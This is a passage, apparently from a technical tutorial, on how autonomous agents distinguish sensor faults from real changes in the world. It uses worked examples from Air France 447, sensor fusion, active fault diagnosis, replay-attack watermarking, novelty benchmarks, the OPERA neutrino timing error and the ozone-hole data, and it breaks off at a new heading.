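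The flight control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one differed too much from the others, the computers rejected it and averaged the remaining two. If those two also disagreed, the computers rejected both and switched to a mode with fewer protections. They also switched to this mode if the speed chosen by the vote fell by more than 30 knots in one second.

All three speeds fell within about four seconds of one another. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the computers switched modes, which removed the protection against a stall. The checks had detected that the speeds were unreliable, but no good speed was left to use. The copilots then made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed and did not recognise the stall. The probe on the copilot's side had cleared permanently within about 43 seconds,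 but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the speeds first fell.

A vote among speed sensors can accept a wrong speed, which is worse than reaching no result, when iced probes give matching wrong readings. The BEA studied 13 similar events on A330s and A340s. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and crews switched it back on during seven of the events. In two of these seven, the aircraft had two matching but wrong speeds. The autopilot could then have moved the controls in ways unsuited to the aircraft's actual speed.

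#### A warning that depended on the same data

Ice also disrupted Flight 447's stall warning. The warning monitors angle of attack, but its threshold depends on the Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound. BEA concludes that the blocked probes probably made all three Mach numbers too low. This raised the threshold to about 10°, well above the measured angle of attack, and stopped the warning.

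Later, the warning stopped because the software rejected the angle-of-attack values. It treated them as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, since air that slow cannot turn the sensors reliably. This rule prevents false warnings, but during the accident it silenced a correct one, because the aircraft was stalled and its extreme situation was causing the extreme readings.

#### Common-mode faults

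In a common-mode fault, a single cause corrupts several sensors in the same way at the same time. In the tank, such a fault could raise all three level estimates by 4 cm and leave every residual at zero. A real rise would produce the same pattern, so an agent would report a change in the world with more confidence than it would from one gauge.

Extra copies of a sensor give little protection against a fault that affects them all. Suppose each of three probes fails independently on one flight in 1,000. At least two then fail on about three flights in a million. If ice blocks all three on one flight in 10,000, it causes multiple failures about 33 times as often as independent faults do. Adding a fourth probe of the same design wouldn't help, because it would freeze too.

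A useful check needs a source that the cause of the sensor's fault cannot also affect. In an example from BEA, an A330 is flying at 35,000 feet into a 30-knot headwind when ice lowers its calculated Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3.

| Quantity | True value | Value shown |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed on the pilots' displays | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Air temperature | −54°C | −31°C |
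| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The aircraft calculates the wind by comparing its airspeed with its speed over the ground. Ground speed comes from motion sensors inside the aircraft, so ice on the probes does not affect it. A sudden change of 279 knots in the calculated wind is not credible, so it could reveal the fault even if all three probes agreed. The investigators used the same kind of redundancy after the accident, when they reconstructed the Mach number from ground speed, wind and temperature.

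The check has to be independent of the sensor at every step up to the decision. On Qantas Flight 72, the A330's primary and secondary flight control computers used different hardware and software, and different teams had written the programs for the two channels of each computer. These differences protected against faults in the computers but could not correct data that was already false when it reached them.

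### Cameras, lidar and radar

Self-driving cars use sensors that work on different principles, and their software often combines the data into a single picture of the road, which is called fusion. Some fusion methods give a degraded sensor less weight or replace its data with another sensor's. In a review of such methods, Possenti and colleagues point out that these methods can hide a fault without identifying the faulty sensor or the cause.

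Suppose the camera measures the distance to the car ahead as 40.5 metres, the lidar as 40 metres and the radar as 55 metres. If the software gives the radar a weight of 1% and splits the rest equally, the combined distance is 40.4 metres. The car can brake correctly, but the combined distance doesn't show that the radar is wrong. A low weight doesn't show that a sensor is faulty either, because a healthy camera may also warrant one at night.

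A hidden fault reduces the protection against the next one. Once the radar has failed, the car has only two independent distance measurements, and if another fault makes them disagree, it cannot tell which is wrong. The A330's design had a similar gap, because its flight control computers could reject an air data unit for the rest of the flight without warning the crew.

Fault diagnosis uses the same comparisons to identify the faulty sensor. Possenti and colleagues describe a method by Jin and colleagues that combines analytical redundancy with measures of how much information the data contain. It sorts camera and lidar faults into predefined types, using radar as the reference and assuming that the radar has no fault.

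Radar is a reasonable reference in fog, which can degrade a camera and a lidar together. If both miss a truck that the radar detects, a majority vote would wrongly report an empty road. But reflections can make a radar report objects that do not exist, and the radar in the recalled Paccar trucks could lose its settings. In such cases, a method that always treats the radar as correct would wrongly identify the camera and lidar as faulty.

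Little research still covers faults across cameras, lidar and radar together. Of the nine earlier surveys, benchmarks and test systems that Possenti and colleagues compare, only two cover all three sensors, and both are surveys without software for inserting faults. A benchmark by Dong and colleagues applies 27 kinds of corruption, but only to cameras and lidar. Most public driving datasets with difficult conditions concentrate on weather, so a diagnostic model trained on them may get many examples of wet lenses and few of cracked ones.

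Possenti and colleagues designed their fault routines to help fill this gap. The software labels each frame with the type of fault, the affected part of the sensor and one of four severity levels. With these labels, developers can test whether a method names the right fault, as well as whether the car still finds the obstacle.

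## Testing a suspect reading by acting

Comparisons between sensors use whatever data happen to arrive, but an agent that can act can also produce new data, for example by moving its camera or draining a little water from a tank. Rising water and a faulty gauge may explain the tank's current readings equally well. They may still lead to different readings after the agent opens a valve to drain some water, which would let the agent tell them apart.

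### Looking again

The simplest test is to take another reading. If a transmission error scrambled one frame of the corridor, the next frame looks normal, but it also looks normal if the first frame caught a flash of lightning.

| Cause of the odd frame | Next frame |
|---|---|
| Transmission error in one frame | Normal |
| Flash of lightning | Normal |
| Scratched lens | Odd |
| Ladder left in the corridor | Odd |

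A second reading helps the agent tell a brief cause from a lasting one, but either kind can be in the sensor or in the world. The second reading is more informative if the agent knows the maximum speed of real changes, such as the limit set by the pump in Klymenko's tank. If the camera still stores the suspect frame, the agent can also request it again. If the new copy is clean, the link damaged the old one.

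Repeating a reading once may not be enough to rule out a sensor fault. On Qantas Flight 72, the flight computers accepted a new value 1.2 seconds after a false spike, while another spike was present.

### Moving the sensor

A smudge on the lens stays in the same place in the picture when the camera moves, while objects in the scene shift. If the camera moves sideways by a distance t, an object at distance Z shifts by

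ft/Z

pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the camera turns by an angle θ instead, anything near the centre of the picture shifts by about f tan θ, whatever its distance. For a camera with f = 1,000:

| What the camera shows | Distance | Shift after moving 10 cm | Shift after turning 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smudge on the lens | 0 | 0 pixels | 0 pixels |
| Ladder | 2 m | 50 pixels | 87 pixels |
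| Door | 10 m | 10 pixels | 87 pixels |
| Tower outside the window | 100 m | 1 pixel | 87 pixels |

For distant objects, turning the camera is a better test than moving it sideways, which hardly shifts them in the picture. Neither movement can distinguish a sensor fault from a real object attached to the camera, such as a robot's own arm, because both stay fixed in the picture. Movement also reveals a frozen camera, because nothing in the picture shifts.

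Haze has no clear edges to track, so the agent can move closer to an object instead. Fog multiplies an object's contrast by exp(−σr), where r is the distance and σ is the fog's density. With a visibility of 100 metres, an object keeps about 14% of its contrast at 50 metres and 38% at 25 metres. Condensation on the lens blurs the object about equally at both distances.

### Self-tests and reference targets

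A built-in self-test feeds a known signal into the sensor's electronics and checks the output. It can reveal a failed amplifier or a broken link, but it bypasses the part of the sensor that responds to the world, so a water gauge with a jammed float still passes the test.

A reference target tests the whole chain by giving the sensor something known to measure, such as a grey card in front of a camera or an empty tank under a gauge. One reference is often too few. A gauge that reads 3.3% too high correctly shows 0 cm in an empty tank, but shows 124 cm when the water is at 120 cm. A second reference at 100 cm would reveal the error, because the gauge would read 103.3 cm. The reference itself can also change. If the grey card fades, a working camera appears faulty. An intermittent fault may also be absent during the test.

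### Choosing an input that separates two explanations

In active fault diagnosis, the agent applies an input designed to make healthy and faulty systems behave differently. *Input design for active fault diagnosis* (Heirung and Mesbah, 2019) gives the example of a car's brakes. A driver travelling at constant speed on a straight road can't tell whether the brakes work, but can find out by lightly tapping the pedal. The paper also notes that automatic controllers can mask faults because they are designed to compensate for deviations.

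Suppose the water gauge reading jumps from 120 cm to 124 cm. Either the water has risen, or the float has jammed at 124 cm while the electronics still add their usual 0.5 cm of noise. To find out which, the agent drains some water and reads the gauge again. The ranges in the table allow for noise of up to 1.5 cm either way, and the times assume the fastest pump speed in Klymenko's simulation. The last column gives the chance of a wrong conclusion from one reading if both explanations were equally likely beforehand.

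| Fall in level | Time needed | Reading if the gauge is healthy | Reading if the float has jammed | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 seconds | 122.5–125.5 cm | 122.5–125.5 cm | 50% |
| 1 cm | 13 seconds | 121.5–124.5 cm | 122.5–125.5 cm | 16% |
| 2 cm | 27 seconds | 120.5–123.5 cm | 122.5–125.5 cm | 2.3% |
| 4 cm | 53 seconds | 118.5–121.5 cm | 122.5–125.5 cm | 0.003% |

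At 4 cm the ranges no longer overlap. Heirung and Mesbah explain that this separation guarantees a correct diagnosis if the noise has fixed limits. Normally distributed noise has no such limits, so the designer chooses an input that makes errors acceptably rare. *ZETA* (2025), an open software library, includes a program that calculates separating inputs for several models at once.

If the water really had risen, draining 4 cm returns it to its normal level, so the test does no harm. If the float had jammed, the test lowers the water from 120 to 116 cm. The agent can reduce this drop by draining only 1 cm and averaging 16 readings, which gives the same 0.003% chance of error. Heirung and Mesbah stress that a test must also keep the system within its operating limits. A fault may be impossible to diagnose in practice because the only informative test would be unsafe.

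#### Inputs that reveal nothing

The same test cannot detect a 4 cm offset in the gauge, because the gauge will read 124 cm minus the amount the agent drains whether the level really rose or the reading is offset.

A larger test can distinguish a gauge that reads 4 cm too high from a real 4 cm rise, because water drains faster from a fuller tank. Suppose the gauge reads 124 cm, and the tank has a base of one square metre and loses 60 litres a minute at a level of 120 cm. The agent closes the inlet and lets the tank drain for 20 minutes. If the level started at 120 cm, it is now 30 cm, and the offset gauge reads 34 cm. If the level started at 124 cm, it is now 32 cm, and an accurate gauge reads 32 cm. Emptying the tank takes about 40 minutes and settles the question, since an offset gauge then reads 4 cm and an accurate one reads 0 cm, but the plant loses the water.

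*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) gives a simple case in which the choice of input determines whether an agent can detect a fault. A system has two controls, and the second may have lost half its strength. If the agent uses only the first control, the healthy and faulty models predict identical readings, however long it waits.

Their method keeps a probability for each possible fault and chooses inputs for which the faults predict clearly different readings. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between the predictions for each pair of faults and maximises the geometric mean of these distances, because an ordinary average can be high even when some faults are inseparable. For example, suppose one input gives two pairs distances of 10 and 0, and another gives them 3 and 3. The first has the higher average (5 against 3), but the second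 has the higher geometric mean (3 against 0) and separates both pairs.

Kong and colleagues simulated a Mars satellite that could lose turning force about any of three axes. With the satellite's ordinary control inputs, the method failed to identify the right condition in more than 45% of trials, even with long records. Deliberately chosen inputs sharply reduced failures, but the reduction was smaller when the researchers halved the available control force.

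In a simulation of two leaking water tanks, the true fault was missing from the method's list in 20% of trials. A version that always chose from the list failed in about 20% of trials no matter how much data it had. The full method can also return no match, and its failure rate fell towards zero as data increased. An agent that may meet something new needs this option. The experiments covered leaks and weakened controls but no sensor faults, so they support the principle more than any particular way of testing a sensor.

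### Falsified readings

An agent that stops when its input looks novel gives attackers a way to stop it. Anyone who can tamper with its data link can scramble the camera's frames or report a water level of 150 cm. The false data only has to be unfamiliar enough for the agent to flag it as novel.

Attackers can also use familiar data to hide a real change. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how the Stuxnet malware sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Before each attack, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it damaged the centrifuges.

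Replayed data have the same statistics as genuine data. The survey *Active Detection against Replay Attack* (Liu, Mo and Johansson) explains that in many control systems, a detector based on prediction errors eventually flags replayed data no more often than normal data. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a detector can also fail in nonlinear systems. *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) describes earlier experiments on a real water-distribution testbed, in which an attacker hid a theft of water by replaying sensor and valve data.

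#### A secret signal in the controls

The defence is to add a small random signal to the control input and keep its values secret. Genuine readings contain the effects of the signal, while a recording contains the effects of an old one. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's simplest model, the system follows

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + b(uₜ + eₜ) + wₜ₊₁

Here x is the water's deviation from its normal level, u is the controller's command, e is the secret signal and w is natural variation. The constant a is the share of a deviation that remains after one step, and b is the strength of the control. If the sensor reports z, the agent calculates two errors:

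- zₜ₊₁ − azₜ − b(uₜ + eₜ), which should contain only the natural variation;
- zₜ₊₁ − azₜ − buₜ, which should contain the natural variation and the secret signal.

Suppose b is 1, the natural variation has a variance of 0.04, and the secret signal has a variance of 0.01. The controller responds only to the latest reading. The table gives the average square of each of the two errors.

| Sensor data | Error with the signal subtracted | Error with the signal left in |
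|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Genuine | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Replayed | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Random changes reversed and reduced to 60% | 0.04 | 0.018 |

The agent can detect the replay by subtracting the current signal, because the old signal remains and the current one has no counterpart in the data. The last row shows a forgery that passes this check but fails the other. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if a sensor passes both checks in the long run, the distortion it adds has zero average power.

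The signal makes control less steady. In this example, it increases the average squared deviation of the water level by 25%, which raises the typical deviation by about 12%. With 200 readings, the replay's excess is about five times the typical error of the estimate. Halving the signal reduces the increase in squared deviation to about 6%, but the agent then needs 3,200 readings for the same confidence. At one reading a second, that takes 53 minutes instead of a little over three.

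The signal has this drawback even if nobody attacks. Chen and colleagues cite methods that apply the signal only at certain times or in response to suspicious readings. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative that encodes each sensor's output and decodes it on arrival. This leaves the control input unchanged but cannot correct a value that was false before encoding.

#### What the signal can and cannot expose

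Satchidanandan and Kumar point out that their method does not distinguish a malicious sensor from a faulty one. It is therefore also useful against ordinary faults, since readings from a jammed float or a link that re-sends old data also lack the current signal. The method requires an accurate model of the system and a trustworthy actuator.

The signal is less useful against an offset. If an attacker adds 4 cm to every genuine reading, the readings still contain the effects of the secret signal. The agent's errors shift by a constant amount, but a lasting extra inflow can cause the same shift, so the attacker can still fake a rise in the water.

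Some real disturbances are easier to tell apart from false data than others. In *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2017) tested secret signals in simulated autonomous vehicles. Their checks distinguished a specified type of sensor attack from the effects of wind, but poorly designed checks confused the two.

An agent can detect an attack on a sensor and still be unable to keep running. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) notes that the method is designed only to detect attacks. Once the agent knows that a sensor's data are false, it has to stop using them. If it has no other source, it has to shut down, so an attacker who wanted a shutdown still succeeds.

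The survey lists demonstrations of the method in a laboratory process-control system and on a real autonomous vehicle. Ahmed and colleagues adapted it to the water-distribution testbed, where they added the signal to a valve's commands without compromising the supply to consumers. They note that the standard method does not suit controls that can only switch on or off, which cannot carry small variations.

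### Tracing failures to the agent, its perception or the environment

Acting can also help engineers find out why an agent failed. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, which generates many simulated environments and tasks, then compares the agent with a separate planner that searches for a successful sequence of actions. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the planner succeeds, and to the environment if no solution exists.

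In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. About 6,815 of 10,000 tasks were impossible. The agent made no errors on the solvable tasks when it had a correct model, but failed about 2,138 of them when its model left out the lava.

This missing information resembles a blind sensor, but Mehta and colleagues built it into the agent from the start. AIProbe has no category for sensor faults. Its planner gets results directly from the simulator, so a failure caused by a broken sensor would count as an agent error. AIProbe also needs a world that responds identically each time, so it could not assign causes for a simulated walking robot whose physics varied slightly between runs. In Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 tasks.

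*TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) includes perception as a separate cause. Its benchmark contains 1,918 recordings of simulated household tasks, each with one inserted problem. In a world problem, an object that the agent needs later moves or changes. In a perception problem, the agent misidentifies an object or perceives one that isn't there. The other problems affect the agent's decisions, its rules or who is in control. The paper calls all of these problems "drift", so the term covers much more than slow sensor error.

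A classifier takes the complete recording as input and predicts the affected part of the system, the responsible party, the mechanism and the starting point. After Zuniga and colleagues removed a data field that revealed the answer, the best classifier identified the affected part with an average F1 score of 0.758, compared with about 0.20 for random guessing. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

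This average includes poor results on telling world problems from perception problems. For a slightly weaker classifier, which scored 0.736, Zuniga and colleagues report that nearly all errors about the affected part confused these two. If it scored between 0.9 and 1 on each of the other three parts, it averaged only 0.34 to 0.49 on world and perception problems. Guessing randomly between the two would score about 0.5.

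A changed world and a sensor fault can leave similar traces, because an agent may fail to pick up a cup that has moved or one that was never there. TRACE tests only whether a classifier can identify the cause from a finished recording. The classifier cannot make the agent look at the table from another angle, so the benchmark does not measure how much such a test would help.

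## How far to trust a novelty flag

A further test, such as turning a camera or draining some water, takes time and sometimes other resources, so an agent cannot run one after every flag. Whether a test is worthwhile depends on the probability that the world has really changed. That probability depends on the detector's accuracy and on how often real changes and sensor faults occur.

### The probability after one flag

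Suppose a delivery robot drives along an office corridor while a detector scores each camera frame for novelty. At any moment there is a 0.1% chance that something in the corridor is new, a 0.5% chance that the camera or its data link is faulty, and a 99.4% chance of neither. The detector flags 95% of frames that show something new, 90% of frames affected by a fault and 1% of ordinary frames. These figures are invented, and they ignore the rare case where a fault and a novelty occur together.

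Bayes' rule gives the probability of each cause after a flag. We multiply each cause's base rate (its probability before the flag) by the chance that it produces a flag, then divide each product by the sum of the three products.

| Cause | Base rate | Chance of a flag | Product | Probability after one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something new | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.00095 | 6.2% |
| Faulty camera or link | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.00450 | 29.2% |
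| Neither | 0.994 | 0.01 | 0.00994 | 64.6% |
| Total | 1 | | 0.01539 | 100% |

The detector flags 95% of novelties, but only about one in 16 of its flags comes from a novelty. It also flags 1% of ordinary frames, which are so common that their flags outnumber those from novelties and sensor faults combined.

A better detector helps only up to a point. If it flagged 0.1% of ordinary frames instead of 1%, the probability of novelty after a flag would rise to about 15%. If it never flagged an ordinary frame, the probability would still be only 17%, because the faulty camera would keep producing unfamiliar frames.

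### Waiting for the flag to persist

Many agents wait for several flags in a row before they conclude that something is new. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes one such agent, WorldCloner. It learns rules that predict the effect of each action, for example that a yellow key opens a door. It declares a novelty when observations contradict the same rule twice in a row, or when its predictions for the same state fail on more than two consecutive visits. It then starts to relearn its rules and its policy.

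Suppose the robot waits for three flags in a row. A new object or a broken camera usually lasts longer than three frames, so we can treat 0.95 and 0.90 as the probabilities that these causes trigger all three flags. If flags on ordinary frames are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million.

| Cause | Base rate × chance of three flags | Probability after three flags |
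|---|---|---|
| Something new | 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095 | 17.4% |
| Faulty camera or link | 0.005 × 0.90 = 0.00450 | 82.6% |
| Neither | 0.994 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000001 | 0.02% |

Repeated flags almost rule out chance, but a fault is still 4.7 times as likely as a novelty, the same ratio as after one flag. Waiting for 30 flags would not change this ratio if both causes last that long. Better maintenance would lower it. If the camera were faulty 0.05% of the time instead of 0.5%, three flags would make novelty 68% likely.

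The assumption of independent noise is also optimistic, because neighbouring frames look alike. A reflection that triggers a flag in one frame is often still there in the next. Suppose each flag on an ordinary frame has a 50% chance of recurring in the next frame. The probability of three flags in a row on ordinary frames is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, and the probability of novelty after three flags drops to 12%.

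WorldCloner can wait for only two violations before flagging a novelty because Balloch and colleagues tested it in simple grid worlds where its learned rules predict almost perfectly. Their three test novelties were a changed key, lava that became harmless and lava that became deadly. None was a sensor fault. If a sensor kept reporting an open door as locked, the agent would detect the same violation twice and flag a changed lock.

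### False alarms per hour

An operator experiences false alarms per hour rather than per frame. The next table uses the robot's 1% false positive rate and assumes that noise is independent and all frames are ordinary.

| Frames | False flags per hour | Runs of three flags | Extra delay from waiting for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 a second | 900 | One every 11 hours | 0.08 seconds |
| 1 a second | 36 | One every 12 days | 2 seconds |
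| 1 a minute | 0.6 | One every 1.9 years | 2 minutes |

At 25 frames a second, waiting for three flags in a row adds almost no delay, but neighbouring frames are also more alike than at lower frame rates, so a false flag is more likely to recur. If each false flag had a 50% chance of recurring in the next frame, the robot would get about 110 false runs of three per hour, compared with one every 11 hours if flags were independent. Spacing the three checks a second apart would make them more independent but add two seconds' delay.

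Requiring flags to persist for longer also makes the detector miss more real changes. An object that passes the camera in half a second cannot meet a rule that requires two seconds of flags. The detector can also miss an object that stays in view if it sometimes fails to flag it. With an independent 95% chance of a flag in each frame, a new object triggers three flags in a row 86% of the time, and ten in a row only 60% of the time.

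### How benchmarks score false alarms

*NovelCraft* (2022) measures this trade-off in a test environment built on the video game Minecraft. Feeney, Schneider and colleagues recorded an agent that gathers materials and assembles a pogo stick. In some runs they inserted unfamiliar objects, such as jukeboxes, or changed the game, for example by adding a thief.

One experiment scored each run by the highest novelty score among its frames. The table shows how an autoencoder that uses only the images performed at two thresholds.

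| Threshold chosen for | Runs with a novelty flagged | Ordinary runs flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection | 95% | 69% | 5.3 frames |
| 95% precision | 66% | 19% | 14.4 frames |

The stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but it nearly tripled the delay and missed a third of the novelties. A precision of 95%, meaning that 95% of flags were correct, is only about ten percentage points better than flagging every run would achieve, because the published rates imply that about 85% of the test runs contained a novelty.

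For single images, Feeney and colleagues weight the results as if a quarter of the images showed something new, since that is roughly the share in a run with a novelty. When they required 80% precision, every detector found fewer than 3% of the new images. At this setting, the autoencoder flagged 2.72% of new images and 0.22% of ordinary ones. If only one image in 1,000 showed something new, as in the robot's corridor, the precision of the same detector would be

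0.001 × 0.0272 / (0.001 × 0.0272 + 0.999 × 0.0022) ≈ 1.2%

The detectors' ranking also depended on the threshold. The detector with the highest AUROC, 0.745, flagged 91% of ordinary images when set to catch 95% of new ones, while the autoencoder, with an AUROC of 0.689, flagged 78%. Feeney and colleagues therefore argue that developers should choose a threshold according to how serious each kind of error is in their task.

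In the SAIL-ON smart-home trials by Holder and colleagues, the novelty starts after about 40 days on average, and a single alarm before then spoils the trial. A false positive rate of 1% a day would spoil about a third of the trials. At its worst, OTACON raised premature alarms in 11% of trials, or roughly one false alarm a year if the daily rate is constant. But every trial contains a novelty, so the results do not show what share of alarms would be correct in homes where novelties are rare.

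SAIL-ON measures delay separately, as the number of days between the start of the novelty and the alarm, and only in trials with a correct detection. OTACON took about one day to detect visitors and 95 days to detect that the sensor readings in one room had gone to zero.

Neither benchmark tests whether a detector can avoid flagging a faulty sensor. NovelCraft's novelties are all changes to the game, and its images come from software that renders them without faults. The smart-home trials treat sensor faults as novelties to detect, and one type even treats a repair as a novelty, because sensors that had been off start working again. The false positives in both benchmarks are flags raised while nothing has changed and every sensor behaves as it did in training. In the corridor example, after three flags, the probability that they are false positives of this kind is 0.02%, and the probability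 that a sensor fault caused them is 83%.

### When a second sensor agrees

A second camera can change the ratio between novelty and fault. Suppose it covers the same stretch of corridor, and its detector flags 95% of real novelties and gives a false flag 1% of the time, whatever the state of the robot's camera. If it also raises a flag after the robot's three, the products become:

- something new: 0.00095 × 0.95 = 0.00090;
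- faulty camera or link: 0.00450 × 0.01 = 0.000045;
- neither: about 0.00000001.

The probability of novelty is now 0.00090 / 0.00095, or about 95%. One flag from an independent camera raises this probability far more than any number of further flags from the robot's own camera.

The result is sensitive to common-mode faults, such as a failure in a shared network. Suppose a tenth of faults affect both cameras, and such a fault always triggers the second detector if it triggers the first. The chance of a second flag after a fault is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The product for a fault rises to 0.00450 × 0.109 = 0.00049, and the probability of novelty falls to about 65%.

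#### OPERA's early neutrinos

In September 2011, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced that neutrinos, which are particles with very little mass, seemed to have broken a law of nature by travelling slightly faster than light. The OPERA detector, 730 kilometres away under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain, had timed neutrinos from CERN's beam. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported, from 15,223 events, that they arrived 57.8 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The effect was more than seven times the statistical uncertainty, so chance was a very unlikely explanation.

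The base rate of such a discovery was extremely low, since many earlier searches had found nothing faster than light. CERN said the result was unlikely to mean a change to Einstein's theory and asked for independent measurements. In November, OPERA repeated the test with pulses only three nanoseconds long and about 20 neutrinos. The neutrinos still seemed early, which ruled out an error in how the researchers had modelled the longer pulses as the cause. But the new test relied on the same clock system in Italy.

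That winter, the OPERA team found a badly connected optical cable. It weakened the light signal that set the detector's main clock, so the clock's electronics responded about 73 nanoseconds late and every neutrino seemed to arrive too early. The clock's oscillator also ran slightly fast, which partly offset the error. In a revised version of their paper, Adam and colleagues corrected both faults and found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

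Data from LVD, a neighbouring detector, showed how long the fault had lasted. In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012), Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues compared the times at which LVD and OPERA recorded the same muons (particles from cosmic rays) crossing both detectors horizontally. The detectors are about 160 metres apart, so the time difference should stay the same from year to year. Across 306 muons, it shifted by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, between August 2008 and December 2011. LVD's three clocks had continued to agree with one another, so the researchers traced the shift to OPERA.

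All the data for the neutrino result came from 2009 to 2011, when the connection was already bad, so comparing early and late neutrinos could not have revealed a constant error. In March 2012, CERN reported that ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso with its own timing system, had measured seven neutrinos travelling at a speed consistent with the speed of light. Those seven were a better check for a clock fault than thousands more from OPERA would have been, because OPERA would have timed them through the same bad connection.

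#### The ozone hole

A second sensor can also be wrong. In the corridor example, if a reliable second camera raised no flag, the probability of novelty would fall from 17% to 1%. If that camera were not working a fifth of the time without anyone knowing, the same result would lower the probability only to about 5%.

NASA's ozone researchers faced this problem in 1984, after their Nimbus-7 satellite had measured very little ozone over Antarctica in October 1983. According to a popular story, NASA's software discarded these readings as bad data, and nobody at the agency noticed the ozone hole until Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported it in May 1985.

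The story is partly true. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017) explains that the software flagged any value below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of total ozone. The software relied on typical profiles of how ozone varies with height. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) adds that the lowest of these 21 profiles contained 200 units. The software could not process much lower values reliably, so it left them out of its ordinary results.

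But the values were still in the archive. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, write that the team found the anomaly within hours of processing the data in mid-1984 and analysed it within days. The team first suspected the ageing satellite but ruled that out. It then compared the readings with those from a trusted ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed normal values, about twice as high as the satellite's.

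The ground instrument was wrong. According to Gavin, its operators had read the wrong channels, and the South Pole group reported in 1986 that the data were invalid. New measurements from the same station confirmed the satellite's low values in October 1984. That December, the NASA team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague, five months before Farman's paper appeared.

Farman gave a less favourable account in an interview quoted in the comments under Gavin's article. He said that NASA had flagged about 70% of that October's data without anyone looking at them, but that it had not deleted the values and knew about them by about January 1985. The two accounts differ on how closely NASA watched its flags, but both contradict the claim that it discarded the data or learned of the hole only from Farman's paper.

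Because the team had kept the readings, it could reprocess them with extra profiles for low ozone. Bhartia and McPeters note that these improvised profiles had the wrong shape at some heights, but the resulting map matched later, corrected maps fairly well.

### When to act

How probable a novelty has to be before an agent acts depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability of novelty. C_false is the extra cost of acting when nothing is new, and C_miss is the extra cost of not acting when something is. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper if

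p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Adding p × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the agent should act when novelty is more than 50% likely. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, it should act when novelty is more than 10% likely.

The threshold depends on the action. The next table lists invented costs for three actions the robot could take and shows the result of applying the rule to the probabilities from the corridor example.

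| Response | C_false | C_miss | Threshold | One flag (6%) | Three flags (17%) | Second camera, some shared faults (65%) | Second camera, independent (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 5 | 95 | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call a guard | 50 | 450 | 10% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relearn the corridor | 900 | 100 | 90% | No | No | No | Yes |

Slowing down has a low threshold because the robot can speed up again as soon as the flag proves false. Relearning has a high threshold because a false flag would teach the robot to treat a fault as normal, and waiting does little harm if the robot saves the unusual frames for later. An agent that relearns after a few consecutive flags, as WorldCloner does, would relearn here at 17%, far below the threshold.

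Holder and colleagues' OTACON retrains only if it flags novelty and its performance has dropped. This prevents needless retraining after a harmless change, but a faulty sensor can also lower performance and so trigger retraining.

The rule also applies to faults. After three flags, the camera or its link is 83% likely to be faulty, so the robot has a strong reason to request an inspection, even if it also calls a guard.

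#### Paying for another test

The agent can also pay for more information before it decides. After three flags, calling a guard immediately has an expected cost of 0.826 × 50 ≈ 41, and doing nothing has one of 0.174 × 450 ≈ 78. Suppose the robot can ask for the second camera's view and will call a guard only if that camera agrees. With independent faults, two kinds of mistake remain:

- a missed novelty, at an expected cost of 0.174 × 0.05 × 450 ≈ 3.9;
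- an unneeded call, at an expected cost of 0.826 × 0.01 × 50 ≈ 0.4.

The total is about 4, so the second view is worth up to 41 − 4 = 37. If a tenth of faults affect both cameras, its value falls to about 33. Even a perfectly accurate test would be worth nothing if it could not change the robot's decision.

A real danger may also do harm while the robot waits for the result. If it did 200 units of harm in that time, the expected harm from waiting would be 0.174 × 200 ≈ 35. The independent second view would then be worth only about 2, and the robot should probably call the guard at once. If the robot can slow down while it waits, it may avoid much of that harm and still get the information.

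#### The Soviet warning of 1983

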